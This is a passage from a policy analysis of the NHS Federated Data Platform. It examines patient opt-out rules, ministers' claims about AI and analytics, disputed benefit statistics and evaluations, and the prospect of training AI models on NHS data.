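A year later NHS England's website included the question "Can patients opt out of sharing their data with the Federated Data Platform?", and the answer began with "No". Some time after 20 November 2023, NHS England changed the answer to say that the National Data Opt-Out "will always be respected". Markham said that the platform would not use confidential patient information for planning or research, but that the new wording made clear the opt-out would apply to any relevant use. The easy-read version still said "No". When a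 peer asked why, Markham repeated his answer word for word, which did not explain the difference.

The NHS would respect the opt-out wherever it applied, but by Markham's account it did not apply to anything the FDP would do. The original "No" was more useful than that assurance to a patient who wanted to keep their records off the platform.

The position was similar in June 2026, when the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) stated that the opt-out "does not currently apply" to any of the platform's products. It gave direct care as the reason "in most cases", and said a controller would have to apply the opt-out if the purpose required it. Byrne had said the day before that the platform was used "solely" to support care. She withdrew that passage in July because it was outside the scope of her statement and might have caused confusion.

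"In most cases" and "solely" don't quite match, and Powell describes both local bodies and NHS England using the platform for planning. The likely explanation is that the opt-out covers confidential patient information, while national planners work with data the NHS has stripped of identifiers. If so, planners can still use data about patients who have opted out.

Take a woman who opted out in 2022 and is now waiting for bowel cancer surgery at a hospital that uses the FDP:

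1. Staff use the hospital's own instance to book her operation. They can see her name and how long she has waited. This is direct care, so her opt-out makes no difference.
2. The hospital sends her details to NHS England for the national data on cancer waiting times. If they go through the NDIT, they arrive in identifiable form, and an engineer with the right permissions could open them. Her opt-out does not currently keep them out.
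3. Privacy software replaces her identifiers with a code before her data go to the national instance for analysis.
4. If NHS England later wants to send the data to a research environment, it must check whether the opt-out applies. If it does, her data should not be included.

Opting out does not affect her treatment. Under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, she can also object to the processing of her data, but the controller can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue.

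The limits of the opt-out are also relevant to a figure Hayman used in June 2023. She said that 48% of adults polled were likely to opt out if a private company ran the platform, and that this would have a "catastrophic impact" on the quality of NHS data. She did not name the poll. It may have been the survey by the campaign group Foxglove that Markham mentioned in his August letter. He said that it was hard to comment on a survey he had not seen, and that it might not have explained the platform fully.

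That was a fair caution, because the wording of such a question affects the answers, and many people who say they are likely to opt out never do. But if people did opt out because of Palantir, their data would have stayed on the FDP for direct care, and the main effect would have been to reduce the data available for planning and research elsewhere. Markham told Brine that clarifying how the opt-out applied to the FDP was a high priority for him, and this example shows why it needed to be.

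### The UK Biobank speech

In the Lords exchange of April 2026 on leaked UK Biobank data, Markham criticised relying on contracts without technical barriers to back them up. He was not talking about the FDP, where the risks are different. An outside researcher who downloads a file has a copy that is very hard to get back, while an engineer in the NDIT works inside a system that logs what they do. But his principle is also relevant to the administrator role. Having to get permission for each data set was a barrier, and for the administrators NHS England now relies more on vetting, contract terms and monthly log checks.

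## What did he say analytics and AI would achieve, and what does the evidence show?

Lord Markham said that hospitals would use the platform straight away to schedule appointments, fill operating theatres and discharge patients sooner, and that AI would later use the data it connected. On 22 June 2023, in an exchange published on Parallel Parliament, he told Lord Lansley that the contract "puts in place a data platform that AI can use". He added that 32 hospitals were already scheduling appointments this way. His phrase "the dynamic discharge of waiting lists" conflated two tools, since Dynamic Discharge helps staff send patients home and a separate tool manages waiting lists.

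### The AI he had in mind

That December Baroness Owen, a Conservative, asked which future technologies might find patterns in health data. According to Parallel Parliament, Markham replied that AI "is only as good as the data that underlies it" and praised the NHS's 50 million primary care and hospital records. He said the NHS was already using them for reading images and for "cancer scans and strokes", and that in future they might allow "intelligent screening" and help to find a cure for dementia.

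The existing uses could not have run on the FDP, which did not open until March 2024. They also had their own funding. In May 2023 Markham told peers that the department had given £123 million to 86 AI technologies through a separate award scheme, for purposes including stroke diagnosis and cancer screening, and he did not mention the platform. The records he praised included those held by GPs, which ministers have kept out of the platform's national version.

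In a written answer two days after his reply to Owen, Markham described the FDP more narrowly, as an upgrade to the NHS's "analytical capability". He put research and innovation under a different programme, Data Capabilities. The written answer describes what the NHS had bought more accurately than his reply to Owen.

He was right that AI needs good data, but connecting records does not correct them. Dr Sarah Scobie, deputy director of research at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that the platform would probably "throw up a lot of data quality issues" at first, because staff have to match each patient's records across several systems.

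### What the pilots showed

In an August 2023 letter to Brine, Markham said that 24 of the 36 pilot trusts were "actively realising benefits", such as faster treatment and fuller operating theatres, but he did not say how NHS England had decided this. He said staff at North Tees and Hartlepool could follow patients from admission and spot problems that might delay their discharge, but he gave no figure for the time saved.

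His one measured result came from gynaecology at Chelsea and Westminster, where theatre utilisation rose from 86% to 93%. Utilisation is roughly the share of planned theatre time that staff use. For every 100 planned hours, the department would have used seven more hours than before, an increase of about 8%, and halved its idle time from 14 hours to seven.

Markham credited better management of data and said the trust had added no staff or other resources. That addresses one alternative explanation but leaves others, such as less staff sickness, a different mix of operations or a general recovery from the pandemic. If a similar hospital without Foundry had gone from 86% to 91% over the same months, five of the trust's seven points would probably have come anyway, and about two could be attributed to the software. Markham gave no such comparison, and no dates for the two figures.

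Brine had also asked about 11 pilots that were paused or suspended. The letter lists a reason for each, and they sort as follows:

| Main reason given | Trust | Position in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Product did not suit the trust, or duplicated its own system | Liverpool Heart & Chest | No change |
| | East Sussex | Never started |
| Trust wanted to change its own processes first | Milton Keynes | No change |
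| | Leicester | No change |
| Too few staff, or key staff had left | Plymouth | No change |
| | Royal Free | No change |
| Other IT work | Chesterfield | Restarting |
| | Newcastle | Restarting |
| | Dorset | Never started |
| Strikes or operational pressure | London North West | Restarting |
| | Sussex | Never started |

Markham called the causes "chiefly logistical and routine", and he was right by number, since nine of the 11 were. Some of these trusts also came back. Dorset has since signed up to the FDP, and Gill, the health minister, told MPs in 2026 that Chesterfield had used it to make better use of its operating theatres.

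The two exceptions were Liverpool Heart & Chest and East Sussex. Liverpool Heart & Chest is a specialist hospital with short, carefully vetted waiting lists, but NHS England had designed the tool for long ones. The trust also wanted to see each patient's whole route through diagnosis, outpatient visits and admission, but the programme could offer only a single list for planned treatment. East Sussex turned the offer down because its existing system already did the job.

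Even the routine reasons for the pauses limit what can be concluded from the successes. Only three of the 11 pilots were restarting. Plymouth did not have the staff to take part, so the trusts that reported benefits were partly those with people and time to spare. Markham said the pauses had not harmed NHS England's understanding of whether the platform was suitable for wider use, but they left it knowing less about how the software would perform in the hospitals that were struggling most.

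### How NHS England counts the benefits

By 2026 ministers were citing much larger numbers. In March Baroness Merron told peers that the platform had "enabled nearly 100,000 extra operations", taken more than 600,000 patients off waiting lists and cut unnecessary bed days by 15% (Hansard, 2026). Foxglove's *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record* quotes a total of 111,589 operations by June. Each number is calculated differently, and NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* explains how.

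For operations, NHS England multiplies a trust's weekly average before it adopted the theatre tool by the number of weeks since, then subtracts the result from the number the trust performed in those weeks. A trust that did 200 a week before and 210 a week over the next 50 weeks has 500 "additional" patients. Because the baseline stays fixed, the trust would add another ten for every further week at 210, even if the whole increase came from hiring two surgeons.

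Merron's figure of 600,000 is a count of waiting list entries that staff have asked to remove using the software, often because the entry is a duplicate or the patient has died or moved away. It is easy to mistake for the number of people treated. Hospitals also tidied their lists before the tool arrived, but NHS England did not record removals then, so the figure has no baseline. Removing these entries helps schedulers by making the list more accurate, but Hennessy, of NHS Greater Manchester, who called them "ghost patients", told MPs that clearing them doesn't necessarily mean anyone else is seen sooner.

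For bed days, NHS England compares the average number of days patients stayed in hospital after doctors had declared them fit to leave, in the year before adoption and in the latest 12 months. *Data Showing Palantir's Positive Impact on NHS Riddled With Errors* (Carroll, July 2026) reported that several trusts had admitted errors in the data behind the 15% reduction. The Financial Times had found delays in the underlying data falling from hundreds of thousands to zero, which is very unlikely to have happened. A month later, *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) responded to findings of "no improvement" with NHS data showing delays cut by as much as 28%. That figure is the best result, so it does not show that the average reduction was correct.

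On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying it could not infer cause and effect from the before-and-after figures because it had not controlled for other variables. Ten days later Gill told the health committee that the platform "has helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures", without mentioning this caveat.

The Office for Statistics Regulation investigated after complaints from the public and journalists. Its *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* reports NHS England's explanation that it had never claimed to show causation in the earlier wording. The regulator welcomed the new sentence. NHS England agreed to put a similar warning on the main benefits page, draw up a schedule for publishing results for each trust, and make clear that hospitals write the case studies on its website and that it does not verify them. The regulator also wanted NHS England's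 statisticians to have more influence over what ministers and press officers say.

### Thirteen trusts with fewer operations

Foxglove obtained trust-level figures under freedom of information law, and the Financial Times analysed them on the day of the June hearing. Of 41 trusts using the theatre tool, 13 had done fewer operations than expected from their earlier performance. Foxglove's *Our investigation shows a third of NHS trusts using Palantir’s FDP tools* (2026) puts their combined shortfall at 9,073 operations.

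That is small beside a national total of more than 110,000. It undermines the idea that the tool reliably produces more operations, but it does not show that the tool made any hospital worse. Foxglove argued that if Palantir takes credit for the rises, it must accept blame for the falls. This is a fair point about consistency, but staffing, strikes or building work could explain either the rises or the falls.

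Outpatient results were more uneven. Chelsea and Westminster accounted for 84% of the 217,846 patients flagged for removal from outpatient lists at 16 trusts, according to Digital Health's *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven*. The other 15 trusts together accounted for about 35,000. Two MPs misstated the figure at the hearing, one as an 84% fall in the hospital's waiting list and the other as 84% of the platform's whole benefit. The Londoner's *Palantir cleared 183,000 patients from one hospital's waiting list. Or did it?* reported that the trust's waiting list was rising fast at the time. The list could grow despite the removals if new referrals arrived faster than staff cleared old entries.

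NHS England replied to the Financial Times by repeating its totals and saying that thousands more patients benefited every month. Palantir said it would apply lessons from the most successful trusts to those where adoption was slower. Neither reply gives a reason to think the software caused the gains.

### The Chelsea and Westminster study

In March 2026 *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* published a study of Chelsea and Westminster, the hospital Markham cited most. The study linked the introduction of the theatre tool in January 2022 to better use of operating theatres at the trust's two hospitals. A month later the journal's sister title, *The BMJ*, reported that the pilot data were flawed.

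The baseline period ended in December 2021, at the height of the Omicron wave of Covid, when sickness and cancellations had emptied operating theatres. Almost any hospital would have improved on that. Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success ‘flawed’, finds analysis* (2026) reports that the journal also found nearly the same decline and recovery at other trusts in the region. Internal NHS data seen by the journal showed "no meaningful difference between FDP adopters and non-adopters".

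Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's UK business, called the article "technically accurate, engineered to mislead". He said the baseline was a 45-week trend and the study itself noted the Omicron problem. He also objected that the journal had not clearly disclosed its reporter's public opposition to Palantir. *The BMJ*'s editor answered that the study acknowledged its limits and that observational research can't establish direct cause and effect.

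Mosley's point about the 45 weeks reasonably answers the charge that the study relied on one terrible month. But a 45-week baseline ending at the close of 2021 begins in February of that year, so all of it falls within the pandemic. Mosley's point also doesn't address the comparison with non-adopters, which is the more damaging finding, though it would be more convincing if the NHS published the data. None of this directly tests Markham's gynaecology figure, which covers one department, but it does show how easily a recovery can be mistaken for the effect of new software.

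### The missing evaluation

In 2023, Brine asked whether the government would publish any evaluation of the pilots. Markham replied that NHS England would "embed continuous evaluation" throughout the programme. NHS England did not award the £700,000 contract for an independent evaluation until February 2026, and Digital Health reported that findings were due in 2029.

When an MP asked Scobie whether she was unconvinced of the benefits, she said, "I don't think we know yet." She thought bringing data together was a good direction for the NHS, but nobody could be sure of the gains without studying what would have happened anyway. Hennessy's survey of NHS data officers suggested that the benefits go mainly to organisations that had relied on spreadsheets and written records. If so, a national average would hide the difference between places with large gains and places with almost none. East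 Sussex's refusal in 2023 was an early hint of this variation.

Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), a draft that the team may still revise, is designed to fill the gap. It begins with the theatre tool and OPTICA, the discharge tool. The researchers will plot each trust's results over time and look for a change in level or trend after the trust began using the software. If utilisation was already rising by one point a quarter, they will attribute only a departure from that trend to the software. Where data allow, they will compare trusts that use a tool with similar trusts that don't, or departments that use it heavily with those that rarely use it. They will deliberately include places where the rollout was slow.

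This is much better than the official method, though the Imperial team accepts that it can't prove causation, since other changes may coincide with the software. But the government extended the contract without the findings, and the next competition is due to start before they arrive. Forecasts of the platform's benefits vary widely. The health department has cited £777 million, from figures published in August 2025, while a minister told MPs in April 2026 that the benefits could reach £2.4 billion over time.

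### The AI now in the platform

The FDP now contains AI, as Markham said it could. On 18 August 2026 the health department told an MP that staff could use the platform's AI tools to summarise information, reduce administration and help build the software that moves data between systems. It cited a product that uses AI to help write discharge summaries, which tell a patient's GP what treatment the patient had in hospital and what should happen next. Doctors spend a lot of time on these summaries, so help with drafting could be valuable, but omitting a change of medicine could harm a patient. The department gave no figures for accuracy or time saved, and did not address the MP's questions about inference and generating timelines from patient data.

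In June the Department of Health and Social Care had said that teams must consider bias, discrimination and human oversight under the government's AI guidance, and must complete a section on automated decisions in every data protection impact assessment. It said that two advisory groups review AI developments, and that the programme takes part in a scheme run by the medicines regulator to test AI in real conditions. It also said that none of the live products made automated decisions.

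That last assurance covers less than it may seem to, because a busy doctor can sign a discharge summary, and so make the decision, but may not notice what the software left out. Human oversight works only if the person has time to check. Outsiders also can't yet judge the system well, because the department was still planning to publish its AI uses under the government's transparency standard. The impact assessments are a weaker safeguard than they should be, given the 2025 error about who could see patient data.

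### Would companies train AI on the data?

In December 2024 Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer who has worked on algorithms for NHS data for 15 years, raised a report that seemed to contradict Markham's assurance that the FDP was not for third-party research. NHS England's chief data and analytics officer had reportedly said at an industry event that the platform would soon be used to train different types of AI model. The speech mentioned OpenAI's ChatGPT and a medical model from Google.

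Tarassenko concluded that patient data were "in effect, being made available" to fine-tune the two companies' models. Fine-tuning changes an existing model by training it further on specialised data, whereas asking a finished model to summarise a record need not change it. By January 2025 he was more cautious, saying that the models would "presumably" be fine-tuned on the platform's data, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records. His evidence was a second-hand account of a speech, and it does not establish that any company received data.

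He supported an amendment that would have treated valuable public data sets as "sovereign data assets", with licences, fees and better terms for British firms. He wanted those rules in place before the NHS made any deals, but he was not trying to keep AI companies out.

The department's two 2026 answers on AI do not mention training outside models on FDP data, or rule it out. When an MP asked Shadbolt in June 2026 whether the platform was meant as a source of research data, he said he would want "much stronger stipulations" before anyone treated it as one.

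Whether such training would break Markham's assurance depends on who controls the trained model. It would be hard to call the training third-party research if the NHS fine-tuned a model for its own hospitals and kept control of it. But if OpenAI or Google could sell the improved model elsewhere, that would go well beyond his statement to Brine that only the NHS and those working for it would use the platform.
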